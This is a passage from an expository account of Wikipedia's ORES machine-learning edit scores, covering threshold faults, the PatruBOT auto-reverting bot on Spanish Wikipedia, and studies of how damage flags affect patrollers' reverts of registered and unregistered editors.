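Hungarian had the same fault, since "ha" means "if" in Hungarian and is common in ordinary prose. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Don't use "ha" as an informal in hungarian*, the developers discussed letting people outside the team maintain the word lists. One suggested storing the words in Wikidata. Another preferred a protected part of each wiki, where vandals could not easily change them. Both plans would have let editors correct a word themselves, but somebody would still have had to rebuild the model after every change,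 because it had learned what a given number of informal words means from the old counts. After the developers accepted the Hungarian correction into the code, they still needed to rebuild the Hungarian model.

Sorting the reports by theme exposed the cause. One wrongly flagged grammar correction could have had many explanations, and a patroller would reasonably have ignored it, but several under one heading pointed to a single word. The editors who found the pattern needed to know Italian and what vandalism looks like, but not how the model worked. An English-speaking developer with the full list of features could easily have missed the pattern.

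### A watchlist half full of red

The fault on Wikidata in November 2017 came from the thresholds. On 15 November, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the developer Ladsgroup changed two lines of the wiki's settings to match new ORES thresholds. An editor then complained that "half my watchlist is red" and that edits by trusted users were labelled "very likely damaging". According to the title of a second report, the filters showed every edit in the watchlist as damaging.

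Nobody explained the cause in that discussion, but the team repaired the fault by rebuilding the Wikidata models "without the proportion details". These details were probably the population rates. If so, a wrong rate may have distorted the reported precision, which the wiki used to choose its thresholds.

The English damage model had a precision of 34% at a damage rate of 3.4%. If someone entered the rate as 40% by mistake, the software would report a precision of 91% for the same setting. A wiki that required 90% precision could then end up with edits flagged "very likely" to be damaging when two out of three of those flags were wrong.

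The team deployed the rebuilt model on 27 November, so the fault may have lasted up to 12 days. The same release changed how ORES handled requests for impossible thresholds and listed a task about ORES answering threshold requests with server errors.

This fault was easy to notice on the watchlist. People who follow the same pages for months get to know who edits them, so a red band beside a trusted colleague's name immediately looks wrong. On the recent-changes page, where most names are unfamiliar, a patroller might have attributed the extra red to a day of heavy vandalism. The editor who complained could only turn off the colours or choose other filters while waiting for developers to replace the model and its statistics.

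### Targets that no threshold can meet

Ten months later, some filters vanished from recent changes and others became useless because updated models missed their targets. Roan Kattouw, who had set the levels for many wikis, reported the problem under his username, Catrope (2018), in *Updated ORES models can no longer satisfy configured threshold requirements*. He called the updated good-faith model for Finnish Wikipedia "really bad", and no threshold gave it a precision of even 15%. The good-faith models for Hebrew and Russian Wikipedia and the damage model for Persian Wikipedia also missed their targets.

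A precision target can become unreachable because precision depends on how well the model separates good edits from bad ones and on how rare the bad ones are. If *b* is the share of edits that are in bad faith, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

To reach a precision of at least *p*, some threshold has to satisfy:

r / f ≥ ((1 − b) / b) × (p / (1 − p))

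The left side is the share of bad edits the model flags divided by the share of good edits it flags. A model that guesses at random has a ratio of 1. In the English sample of 20,000 edits, 2.6% were in bad faith, so 15% precision needs a ratio of about 6.5, and 90% precision needs about 330. If a weak model's best ratio is 4, no threshold can raise its precision above about 10% on a wiki like that.

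The software can't set up a filter level when ORES has no threshold for it, which explains the missing filters. By contrast, some threshold always meets a recall target, however bad the model, because a threshold of zero flags every edit, including all the bad ones, as happened on Finnish Wikipedia in 2023. The filter then stays on the page but may no longer filter anything.

A developer on the ORES team could explain only the Finnish failure. The team had trained that model partly on data from FlaggedRevs, software that lets trusted users approve versions of a page. Approval is a doubtful substitute for a judgement about intent, since a reviewer can decline to approve an edit for reasons other than bad faith. The other failures surprised the developer, who said that models met a strict target only some of the time because training involves randomness.

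A few harmless edits with high scores can cause this at the strict end of the scale, where there are few test edits. If the highest-scoring edit is harmless, precision can't reach 90% until at least nine damaging edits follow it. If the top three are harmless, it takes at least 27. Retraining changes the order slightly, so the new version may be unable to meet a target that the old one barely met, even if the two are about equally good.

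The developer thought the models performed a bit better than their statistics indicated. This didn't help patrollers much, because the wikis set their thresholds from those statistics. More labelled edits would have made the statistics steadier, and the developer suggested new labelling campaigns for some of the wikis, whose data still dated from 2015 and 2016.

Kattouw noticed the failures only because a page that lists a wiki's ORES models had started producing error notices. A missing filter is harder to notice than a red watchlist, since an editor who finds fewer options in the menu may well assume that someone removed one on purpose. A colleague proposed an automatic check for obvious shortcomings each time the team built its models. The check could not pause for human input, because the builds had to run unattended. In February 2019, more than four months after the report, Halfaker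 gave the task normal priority.

### Why staff still chose levels by eye

Software can find the threshold that meets a target, but when there isn't one, the choice of what to give up is hard to automate. A developer could lower the required precision, remove the level or make the remaining level cover more edits. The best choice depends on what the label leads reviewers to expect and which other levels the wiki has. One possibility mentioned on Wikimedia Phabricator was to leave a weak model with a single level, "likely damaging", because its scores were too coarse to justify more.

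The same problem exists when a threshold meets the precision target but catches very little damage. If it has 90% precision but catches only 1% of the damage, a patroller who selects it will usually get an empty page. Kattouw's checks of recall could reveal such cases. He collected the figures with a small web tool, which broke for a while because it sent so many requests at once that the server refused them.

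This arrangement depended on somebody remembering to check the thresholds. Kattouw wrote in 2018 that the team had never re-evaluated them after first setting up each model. In July 2019, the developers were still working through the wikis one at a time, according to a task list on Wikimedia Phabricator. They had updated the thresholds for Dutch Wikipedia and introduced the filters on Chinese Wikipedia, but had not yet updated the Serbian thresholds or introduced the filters on Japanese Wikipedia.

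### Old scores that disappeared after an update

Wikimedia Phabricator's *UX check RC Filters in beta (revscoring 2.0/thresholds release)* describes another fault, which a tester on a trial wiki found before it could reach many patrollers. After a model update, older edits no longer showed damage scores. The scores were still in the database under the old version of the model, but the recent-changes page looked up only scores from the current version.

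On a live wiki, someone who filtered for "very likely bad" would have seen only edits saved after the update. Recent changes go back up to 30 days, so the list could have been incomplete for a month. Patrollers might have taken the short list as a sign that vandalism had fallen.

The developers considered three repairs:

- They could do nothing and treat the older edits as if they had no score.
- They could use the old scores with the new thresholds, which might give strange results because the two versions use the scale differently.
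- They could score the latest edits again with the new model and ignore the old scores.

They preferred the last option. The team already had a script for it, which it used when first introducing ORES on a wiki. One participant suggested making it a regular part of every model update. This option takes some computing time, but it keeps each score matched with thresholds from the same model version.

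The tester also found that more edits than before fell into all three nested "problems" levels. A more puzzling edit, on Polish Wikipedia, counted as both "very likely good" and "very likely bad faith". Two separate models produce these labels, and the software does not require them to agree. The tester did not consider either case a bug but wanted to see such edits much less often.

### PatruBOT and the missing patroller

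These faults all affected what patrollers saw, but a patroller could still open the edit and disagree with the flag. On Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built a bot, PatruBOT, that reverted every new edit with an ORES score above a certain threshold, without anyone checking the edit first.

Confused Spanish-speaking editors filled the ORES team's discussion pages with questions about why ORES rated their edits poorly. The team could not make sense of the complaints until someone mentioned the bot. After reading the bot's code, the team concluded that its threshold for undoing edits was far too low, so it was undoing many good ones.

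Halfaker and Geiger don't give the threshold, though they mention 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as possible settings for a bot. Even a sensible-looking number could have been a bad choice. About half the English edits scoring around 0.9 in 2016 were harmless, so an operator who read 0.9 as "90% sure" would have expected far fewer mistakes. The Spanish model was different and its scores may have been better or worse, which is a good reason to set a bot's threshold from the test results for its own wiki.

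A change of model may have increased the bot's false alarms. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy ORES filters to Spanish Wikipedia*, an editor blamed the false alarms on an old model that predicted reverts. Another participant replied that the bot was already using the newer models for damage and good faith, and that ORES had switched off the old one on Spanish Wikipedia. The general impression was that false alarms had increased after the change, which the participant called "very unexpected". The increase would be less surprising if the operator had kept the same threshold, because thresholds do not carry over from one model to another. The discussion does not establish whether the operator did so.

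Spanish Wikipedia did not get the filters for human patrollers until 1 March 2018, when the bot's false alarms were already a known problem. The bot had therefore acted on the scores before patrollers there had a chance to get used to them on recent changes and learn how often a high score is wrong.

On English Wikipedia, the threshold of 0.299, meant for people who review edits before reverting them, flags 17,000 edits a day, and nearly four-fifths of them are harmless. A patroller spends about six seconds on each harmless edit and moves on, and its author never finds out that the model flagged it. A bot using the same threshold would revert more than 13,000 good edits a day.

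Raising the threshold to reach 90% precision sharply reduces the number of good edits reverted. On the figures from November 2016, a bot would revert about 530 edits a day, and about 53 of them would be good. Each wrong revert still does more harm than a wrong flag, because the editor sees the work disappear and may not know how to object, and a newcomer may not edit again.

Spanish Wikipedia had rules for bots. *Ediciones automáticas en Wikipedia en español* (Obregón and Candela, 2026) explains that operators must ask the community for authorisation, and that the standard form includes the kind of task and a description of what the bot will do. It does not list an error rate or a threshold among the fields. Many bots also ran without formal approval, usually because they made few edits or worked slowly. An editor noted on Wikimedia's issue tracker that, under local policy, "A bot needs a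 human controller". This rule gives people someone to complain to but does not require the controller to look at each revert.

An approved bot can also get another kind of "flag", a mark on its account that hides its edits from recent changes so they do not flood the list. This makes sense for a bot that fixes links, but for a bot that reverts people's edits, it would keep errors off the page where patrollers are most likely to catch them. Obregón and Candela cite research that found bots that enforce rules cause more conflict than bots that do routine chores, though they do not discuss PatruBOT.

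Editors' complaints drew attention to PatruBOT's errors, and volunteers then systematically collected and assessed the bot's reverts on ordinary wiki pages. They agreed that it was making too many mistakes and should stop until someone had fixed it. A volunteer administrator then blocked the bot's account, which stopped it immediately and required no action from the ORES team or the Foundation.

This was a much quicker remedy than the editors had for a bad model, because they could decide whether a program was allowed to act on the Spanish model's scores but could not have retrained the model themselves. They could also recognise that a reverted edit had been fine without understanding how the model worked. But the audit began only after the bot had undone people's work. A trial in which PatruBOT listed the edits it would have reverted could have given the volunteers much the same evidence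 without harming anyone.

In 2018, another bot, SeroBOT, took over. It also reverted edits automatically, but with a higher threshold, which protects more good edits and leaves more vandalism to human patrollers. Halfaker and Geiger report that it was still running in 2020.

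## 2019 to 2021: What a flag does to reviewers' decisions

TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how much the filters' flags affect patrollers' decisions on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They found that patrollers revert edits scored just above a threshold much more often than edits scored just below it. They also asked whether flags make patrolling fairer to people without accounts, a question disputed since before the filters existed.

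### Do patrollers look too hard at unregistered editors?

The philosopher Paul de Laat (2016), in *Profiling vandalism in Wikipedia*, compared patrolling with the work of tax inspectors and airport guards, who can't check everyone and so choose whom to check using a profile, a set of traits that tend to go with an offence. De Laat took this framework from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and thought profiling edits was mostly good. He estimated that about 8.5% of edits to English Wikipedia were vandalism, which is the rate a patroller would find by opening edits at random. Users of STiki found vandalism in 15% to 25% of the edits they opened, even though bots had already removed the clearest cases.

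De Laat objected to what he called "overuse". Huggle and STiki used the lack of an account in scoring an edit, and also showed the patroller that the editor had no account. A patroller who treats this as a further reason for suspicion counts the same fact twice. According to de Laat, this can happen when a Huggle user picks an edit from the queue because it is anonymous, and again when a patroller examines the edit and gives its author less benefit of the doubt.

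The lack of an account does help predict vandalism. De Laat cited figures in which unregistered editors made 97% of vandalising edits, though he warned that they were not very accurate. He argued, mainly on moral grounds, that patrolling tools should neither display whether an editor is registered nor use it in their scores, because Wikipedia rests on a "social contract" under which people with and without accounts are equals. He named ORES, then still in development, as one of the systems that would have to change. He thought the harm to individual editors was small, since most never learn that anyone has checked their edit.

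He also expected scores to lose little accuracy without this feature. That was probably too optimistic for ORES, since the English model ranked edits noticeably worse when Halfaker left out both registration and account age.

A reviewer in The Signpost's *AI-generated articles and research ethics; anonymous edits and vandalism fighting ethics* (2016) found no evidence for the social contract. Wikipedia had long required an account for creating articles and for voting in some elections, restrictions the reviewer considered more serious than extra scrutiny. The reviewer also noted that de Laat had not tested whether patrollers give too much weight to editors' anonymity.

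TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested something close to this. If patrollers concentrate on unregistered editors, they will overlook some damage by registered editors. A flag should then make the most difference to edits by registered editors, because patrollers would have checked many of the unregistered editors' edits anyway.

### Comparing edits on either side of a threshold

Comparing flagged edits with unflagged ones would not isolate the effect of flagging, because flagged edits are worse on average and patrollers would revert more of them even if nobody could see the flags. An experiment could hide the flags from some patrollers at random, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues preferred a method that does not experiment on people without their consent.

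That method is called regression discontinuity. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, explain it with an exam. Students who pass have better prospects than students who fail, but they are also better students. To isolate the effect of passing, a researcher can compare students who barely passed with those who barely failed. The two groups are almost equally good, so a sharp difference in their prospects probably comes from passing.

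On Wikipedia, the score takes the place of the exam mark. If the threshold for "likely damaging" is 0.823, an edit scoring 0.82 gets no such flag and one scoring 0.83 does, although they are about equally likely to be damaging. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Subtract the threshold from each edit's score to get its distance from the threshold.
2. Keep only edits within 0.03 of the threshold.
3. Fit one line to the revert rate below the threshold and another to the rate above it.
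4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold itself.

The third step matters because an edit scoring 0.85 is slightly more suspicious than one scoring 0.80, even over so short a range. The lines account for that gradual rise, so that only the sudden jump counts as the effect of the flag. Written as an equation, the model is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × distance + *c* × distance × flagged + *τ* × flagged

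Here *p* is the chance of a revert, and "flagged" is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The starting level *a* differs between wikis, *b* is the slope below the threshold, and *c* is the change in slope above it. The effect of the flag is *τ*. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, *τ* was 1.23, which multiplies the odds of a revert by e^1.23, or 3.4. If 5.6% of edits just below the threshold are reverted, the odds are 0.059. The flag raises them to 0.203, a revert rate of about 17%.

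The method assumes that editors can't control which side of the threshold their edits fall on, and that nothing else changes abruptly at that score. The first assumption seems safe, since hardly anyone would adjust vandalism to get a particular score, such as 0.82. Wang and Zhu, who later used the same method, compared edits just above and just below the thresholds and found no jump in length, number of external links or longest run of a repeated character.

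TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the scores ORES recorded when each edit was made. They worked out which thresholds were in force from the Wikimedia Foundation's deployment logs, because thresholds changed whenever a model was replaced or a community asked for a different setting. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author restored an earlier version of the page within 48 hours. About 16.9 million edits were close enough to a threshold to include. From these, they sampled up to 5,000 for each combination of language, type of editor and outcome, then weighted the sample to match the full set.

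### How far the revert rate jumps

The flags made a big difference at the two lower thresholds. The rates below are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia, but the analysis assumes that a flag multiplies the odds by the same amount on every wiki.

| Flag | Revert rate just below | Revert rate just above | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | About 5.6% | About 17% | 3.4 |
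| Likely damaging | About 25% | About 47% | 2.7 |
| Very likely damaging | About 73% | About 80% | 1.5 |

TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe the effect as greatest at "maybe damaging", which is true of the odds of a revert. But the flag adds the most reverts at "likely damaging", about 22 per 100 edits, compared with nearly 12 at the lowest threshold and 7 at the highest. Patrollers already revert most edits near the highest threshold without the strictest flag, so that flag can add fewer reverts.

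Edits just below and just above the "likely damaging" threshold are almost the same, yet patrollers revert 25% of those below it and 47% of those above it. They must be missing damage just below the threshold, undoing good edits just above it, or both.

To revert an edit, a patroller must first decide to open it and then decide to undo it. Suppose patrollers revert half the edits they open. The revert rate would rise from 25% to 47% if the flag led them to open 94% of the edits instead of 50%, which is what the designers of the filters wanted. But the rate would rise by the same amount if patrollers opened half the edits with or without the flag, and reverted 94% of the flagged ones they opened instead of 50%. In that case, the colour would be swaying their judgement. The study counts reverts but not visits to the diff, so its data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

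The second possibility is some cause for concern at the "maybe damaging" level. This level began at a score of about 0.15 on English Wikipedia in 2017, and even at scores around 0.5, only 8% of the edits in Halfaker's sample were damaging. If later versions of the model were at all similar, very few of the edits just above the threshold were damaging, yet 17% of them were reverted. People also revert edits for reasons that volunteers might not label as damage, such as preferring the old wording, but it seems unlikely that most of the extra reverts removed damage that patrollers would otherwise have missed.

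### Registered and unregistered editors

The effect was larger for registered editors at both of the lower thresholds.

| Flag | Editor | Revert rate just below | Revert rate just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |

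Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, patrollers reverted edits by unregistered editors more than twice as often as edits with similar scores by registered editors. The gap shrank from 18 percentage points just below the threshold to less than 6 just above it. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, it shrank from about 9 points to 5.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues treat this as a move towards demographic parity, a standard of fairness under which two groups have the same chance of an outcome, here a revert. In a blog post about the study, they explain that patrollers watch unregistered editors with or without flags. The flags mainly help patrollers find damage by people they would not have suspected.

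At the "very likely damaging" threshold, by contrast, the flag had a somewhat larger effect on unregistered editors. It multiplied their odds of being reverted by between 1.43 and 1.62, compared with between 1.11 and 1.49 for registered editors. Far fewer edits fell near this threshold, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues trust their results here least.

The narrower gap between registered and unregistered editors is a poor measure of success here. It narrowed because patrollers reverted registered editors much more often when edits were flagged, but flags also raised the revert rate for unregistered editors from 33.5% to 50.2%. Careful contributors without accounts gain nothing from registered editors being reverted more often too.

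Unregistered editors are also much more likely to have an edit in this range, and they made 87% of the edits near the "likely damaging" threshold. If the English rates apply to the whole set, flagging 1,000 such edits would lead to roughly 145 more reverts of unregistered editors and 39 more of registered ones. Unregistered editors would therefore receive nearly four-fifths of the extra reverts. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, where they made 45% of the edits, they would receive about a third.

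### A biased score and a fairer result

TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested the ORES models in use on 19 December 2020 for bias. For each type of editor, they compared the number of damaging edits the models predicted with the number volunteers had found in labelled edits. For example, if a model predicts 300 damaging edits by unregistered editors and volunteers found only 200, the model is biased against that group. The models overestimated damage by unregistered editors and, to a much lesser extent, by editors without user pages.

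In the blog post, the team calls it particularly surprising that flags from such a model could reduce bias in what patrollers do. This could happen because patrollers without flags might go almost entirely by whether the editor's name is an IP address, while the model also uses the content of the edit.

The bias makes the revert rates harder to interpret, though. If ORES exaggerates the damage that unregistered editors do, their edits are probably less damaging than registered editors' edits with the same score, so reverting both at the same rate would be unfair to unregistered editors. Even with a flag, their edits were reverted a little more often.

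Some of the larger jump for registered editors could come from the model's bias, although TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that the bias runs in the wrong direction to explain it. If patrollers opened every flagged edit and judged each one fairly, the flag would cause more reverts in whichever group did more real damage at that score. With this bias, that group would be registered editors, even if patrollers had not become any less suspicious of IP addresses.

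The revert rates just *below* the thresholds better support De Laat's suspicion. There, patrollers reverted unregistered editors two to three times as often as registered editors with similar scores, even though the unregistered editors' edits were probably less damaging. That looks a lot like overuse, but it could also mean that patrollers are too lenient with registered editors, since comparing the groups can't show which one they treat correctly.

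### The opposite result for editors without user pages

De Laat also listed the lack of a user page, which turns a registered editor's name red, as a trait that might attract undue suspicion. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only registered editors, split by whether they had a user page.

This time the flag widened the gap, from less than 2 percentage points below the "maybe damaging" threshold to nearly 11 points above it. The revert rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without user pages, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with them. At the two higher thresholds, the estimates were too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. This isn't surprising, because editors with user pages made only 687 of the roughly 394,000 edits near the highest threshold.

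TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer several explanations. Patrollers may pay little attention to red names, which would leave little excess suspicion for the flags to replace. The small gap below the threshold fits this. The model's bias against editors without user pages may also outweigh any reduction in suspicion from the flags. Or flags may replace some cues, such as an IP address, and reinforce others. A patroller who sees a colour beside a red name may feel surer that the edit is damaging than either cue alone would justify.

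This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that flagging especially increases reverts of "established editors with positive social signals". At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the registered editors most affected were those who had not yet made a user page. Registered editors with and without user pages made similar numbers of edits near that threshold, so about four in five of the extra reverts of registered editors would have affected those without pages.

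In 2016, an editor replying to the Signpost review complained that de Laat divided people into registered and unregistered, when the real division was among unregistered editors, new accounts and trusted accounts. The editor thought the main difference was between how Wikipedia treats its regulars and how it treats everyone else. The user-page result fits this view better than an explanation based on anonymity alone. The result also matters for keeping newcomers, since many of the edits flagged as "maybe damaging" come from well-meaning newcomers, according to TeBlunthuis and colleagues.

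### When someone undoes the revert

A higher revert rate is good if the extra reverts remove damage and bad if they remove decent work. To tell which it was, TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked whether a third person, neither the edit's author nor the patroller who reverted it, had undone the revert. They called such reverts controversial, reasoning that the third person had seen the revert and judged it wrong by the community's own standards.

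The researchers had two competing predictions about how flags would affect controversial reverts. Patrollers in a hurry might follow the flags too readily and copy the model's mistakes, which would make these reverts more common. Or the flags might replace personal hunches with a shared standard, which would make them less common.

For unregistered editors, the share of reverts that were controversial fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at "likely damaging" and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". There was no clear change at "maybe damaging", or at any level for editors without user pages. The study could not establish whether the effect differed between types of editor.

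These changes are small. At "likely damaging", the odds of controversy fell by between 3% and 15%, but the paper's range for the change on English Wikipedia runs from a fall of 0.55 percentage points to a rise of 0.27 percentage points.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the fall as evidence that flagging lowers the false-positive rate of patrolling as a whole, in other words the share of harmless edits that patrollers revert. Their own figures point the other way. Consider 1,000 edits by unregistered editors near the "likely damaging" threshold:

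| | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | 335 | 502 |
| Share of reverts that are controversial | 3.08% | 2.81% |
| Controversial reverts | 10.3 | 14.1 |

The share fell, but there were so many more reverts that the number of controversial ones rose by more than a third. The edits on both sides of the threshold are nearly the same, so about the same number of them are harmless. If controversial reverts are a fair guide to mistaken ones, patrollers wrongly reverted *more* of the harmless edits above the threshold. What improved slightly was the precision of the reverts. (At "very likely damaging", a similar sum with the rates for all editors gives about 24 controversial reverts before and 23 after, which is hardly a change.)

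Even the fall in the share may not mean that patrollers made better decisions. A bad revert stands unless a third person comes across it, looks at the original edit and cares enough to act. That person may see the same flag and assume that the patroller was right. Flags may also bring reverts sooner, before people who follow the page have seen the edit. In either case, fewer people would challenge a revert even if it was just as likely to be wrong.

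A rate of about 3% is also probably well below the true share of mistakes, because many wrongly reverted newcomers have nobody to defend them. A more convincing test would be to show volunteers a sample of reverted edits from both sides of the threshold, hide the flags and (as in Wiki Labels) the editors' names, and ask them which edits should have been reverted.

### A large effect from a level hidden by default

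The effect at "maybe damaging" is also strange because the yellow flag for this level seemed to triple the revert rate even though, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues note, it is off by default.

The patrollers who do most of the reverting may also be the ones who change their settings. Many of them may filter for "may have problems" instead of using the colour, which would produce a sharper jump than a yellow band because edits below the threshold don't appear on the page. Few people had chosen the widest setting in the older ORES tool, but one busy patroller can revert hundreds of edits in a day, so even a small group could have a noticeable effect.

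It is less clear that such a group could triple the rate across 23 wikis. Wang and Zhu also used a nearly identical design and got very different results. They studied edits from 2019 and 2020 on the 17 wikis that had all three levels, again using edits with scores within 0.03 of each threshold.

| Flag | TeBlunthuis and colleagues: odds multiplied by | Wang and Zhu: odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
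| Maybe damaging | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Likely damaging | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| Very likely damaging | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A revert rate of 5.6% would rise to 5.7%, not 17%, using Wang and Zhu's figure for "maybe damaging". Only the strictest flag had an effect a patroller might notice, an increase of about 3 percentage points.

Wang and Zhu also divided the wikis by size. The "maybe damaging" flag had a large effect on the seven small wikis, which have fewer than 100,000 edits a month, and almost none on the others. The "very likely damaging" flag had its largest effect on large wikis and no detectable effect on small ones. They conclude that small communities use the filters to find anything doubtful, while large ones use them to find the worst damage quickly.

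The workload makes this plausible. A wiki with 100,000 edits a month gets about 3,300 a day. If "maybe damaging" flags a quarter of them, patrollers can review a day's flagged edits in about an hour and a half at 10 edits a minute. On English Wikipedia, reviewing a day's edits with a setting that wide takes around 60 hours, so few people there have any reason to turn it on.

On the small wikis, though, edits with higher scores had lower revert rates just below the threshold, which should not happen if the model works. Part of the estimated jump in the revert rate at the threshold may therefore come from a poorly fitted line. The effect was also large only in terms of odds. Patrollers reverted very few edits near the threshold, and the flag raised the rate by about 2.4 percentage points.

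Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found 14.2 million edits near the "maybe damaging" thresholds, while Wang and Zhu found only 2.7 million. Near the strictest thresholds, the counts were similar, about 395,000 and 409,000. Leaving out six wikis probably doesn't explain this pattern, so the teams may have used different thresholds or scores for some wikis.

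Wang and Zhu describe thresholds that vary between wikis but do not mention changes over time. If the real threshold had moved from 0.15 to 0.17 and they were still using 0.15, they would have counted an edit scoring 0.16 as flagged when no patroller saw a flag. Such mistakes blur the jump at the threshold and push the estimated effect of a flag towards zero. The first study tracked threshold changes, which is a good reason to take its larger figures seriously.

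But the first study sampled up to 5,000 edits from each combination of wiki, editor and outcome, so a small wiki could supply about as many as a large one, and the results depend heavily on the weights that correct for this. The study's estimate of *τ* for "maybe damaging", 1.23, is close to the 1.26 that Wang and Zhu found on small wikis alone. This may be a coincidence, or small wikis may have had too much influence on the first study's estimate.

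In the version of the blog post that Hill republished in January 2026, TeBlunthuis and colleagues still say that Wang and Zhu "replicated much of our work". Both studies found that flags raise the revert rate and that "maybe damaging" affects registered editors more, but the sizes of these effects differ. Wang and Zhu found no clear difference between registered and unregistered editors at the two higher levels. At "maybe damaging", the flag narrowed the gap on small wikis, widened it on medium-sized ones and had no detectable effect on large ones. The tripled revert rate is best treated as a high, unconfirmed estimate, and the claim about fairness may hold only on some wikis.

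Wang and Zhu also found that the two wider flags had more effect on pages that few people had edited recently. This supports the idea that flags work by drawing attention, since someone is likely to notice a bad edit on a busy page anyway.

### What a jump at the threshold can't measure

Bots may have made some of the reverts at the highest threshold. TeBlunthuis and colleagues knew that bots on some wikis reverted edits above the "very likely damaging" threshold. They excluded edits made by bots, but this does not remove people's edits that bots reverted. A bot that uses the same threshold as the flag would produce a jump at the same point, so bots may account for part of the rise from 73% to 80%.

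Huggle is less of a problem because it used the ORES score as one input to its own ranking, so an edit that crossed a threshold in the filters got no special treatment in Huggle.

The results also apply only to edits that score close to the thresholds. An edit scoring 0.6 on English Wikipedia is well above the "maybe damaging" threshold and well below the "likely damaging" one, so the study provides little evidence of how a flag affects reviewers' decisions about it.

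The study also doesn't show whether reverts increased across Wikipedia after the filters arrived. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare the periods before and after ORES, but revert rates varied too much over time for them to isolate a change. Flags may therefore mostly shift patrollers' attention from some edits to others. Suppose a patroller opens 100 edits in an evening, with or without flags. With flags, more of the 100 come from above the threshold and fewer from below it. The revert rate rises for edits above the threshold and falls for those below it, so the gap between the two rates overstates how much extra damage the patroller catches.

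TeBlunthuis and colleagues also point out that editors did not get accounts or user pages at random. Registered and unregistered editors may differ in ways that neither the score nor the patroller's suspicion captures, such as the kinds of pages they edit. To separate these influences, researchers would need an experiment that varies both the flags and what patrollers can see about the editor.

### Ranking edits instead of flagging them

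This research method depends on the thresholds being arbitrary, but TeBlunthuis and colleagues think that arbitrariness is also a flaw. An edit scoring 0.83 gets far more attention than one scoring 0.82, although there is almost no difference between the two. The researchers question whether it is fair to use thresholds for flags at all, since patrollers' decisions become as arbitrary as the thresholds.

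They prefer a ranked queue like Huggle's, which patrollers work through from the top. Edits with nearly equal scores would then be next to each other, and patrollers would give each edit attention roughly in proportion to its risk. De Laat reached a similar position through a different argument. He wanted a single ordered queue without Huggle's coloured warnings, and patrollers who judged each edit without seeing whether its author had an account.

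A ranked list still has a cut-off, because patrollers stop when they run out of time. But the cut-off moves with the number of people at work, so edits with the same score aren't missed every day. On a quiet night, patrollers might work down to edits scoring 0.4, while on a busy afternoon they might never get below 0.9.

Ranking edits by score would not reduce the bias in the scores, and it might make the consequences worse. Unregistered editors made 94% of the edits near the "very likely damaging" threshold, so a patroller who worked down from the top would see almost nobody else's edits for some time. The study's most hopeful result was that flags led patrollers to damage by registered editors, but those editors' edits are mostly further down the list, and a patroller with half an hour might never reach them.

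## 2020 to 2024: What editors wanted from the scores, and attempts to audit them

Whether patrollers should get flags or a ranked queue depends partly on what they want from the scores. In *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people with a stake in ORES: seven editors, two volunteer developers, two outside researchers, and five people who had worked on ORES or for the Wikimedia Foundation. One of those five was Halfaker, who was also an author of the study, so his colleagues analysed the interviews and wrote up the results without him.

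### What the interviewees agreed on

Smith and colleagues expected editors, developers and staff to want different things, but they found no obvious conflict between the groups. Five values came up across all of them:

1. ORES should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia.
2. People should make the final decisions.
3. Tools should suit people who work in different ways.
4. ORES should encourage good relations with all kinds of editors, including newcomers.
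5. The community should have ways to establish which people and which algorithms it can trust.

Editors who commented on a draft of the findings agreed with the list and stressed that human authority was critical.

Newcomers had little input, though. The least experienced editor in the study had made about 300 edits, while the recent-changes filters classify only editors with fewer than 10 edits as newcomers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers were hard to recruit. People who had left Wikipedia after an early revert would have been even harder to find, and they might have ranked the values differently.

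Because a person would check each flagged edit, the editors interviewed preferred thresholds that catch more damage, even if they also raise more false alarms. The ORES team had taken the same position in the 2017 argument over "needs review". The interviews give that position some support, but only from a few people.

The design of a tool can also push patrollers towards reverting edits they would rather fix. Halfaker gave the example of Huggle, which had no button for editing the page. A patroller who found an almost good edit could revert it with a click but had to open a browser to fix it, so patrollers reverted many such edits. A more accurate model wouldn't help here, because the patroller already knows that the edit is worth saving.

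Timo Tijhof, a volunteer developer, said that hunting vandals and helping beginners are different modes of work and that switching between them is very difficult. Someone who has just reverted 20 vandals may be impatient with a beginner who broke a table. The filters can separate the two kinds of edit, but Tijhof pointed out that the interface doesn't make clear that these are two different jobs.

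### Saving patrollers' time and keeping newcomers

Tijhof also thought that fast reverting discouraged well-meaning editors, who save an edit and learn seconds later that it is gone. Tijhof called this process "very reactive and very combative". Patrollers could leave such edits for later, since a syntax error does little harm if it stays up for half an hour or even a day.

That would require software to pick out well-meant mistakes. The ORES models did this so badly on English Wikipedia in 2017 that a delay based on their filter levels would have protected almost nobody. Delaying reverts for all new editors would protect more of them, but it would leave new vandals' work on the page for longer.

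Slow reviewing can discourage newcomers too. Ohanwe Emmanuel, the editor with about 300 edits, complained that drafts of new articles wait months for a reviewer. Saving patrollers' effort therefore doesn't always conflict with treating newcomers well, if some of the time saved on recent changes goes to reviewing drafts.

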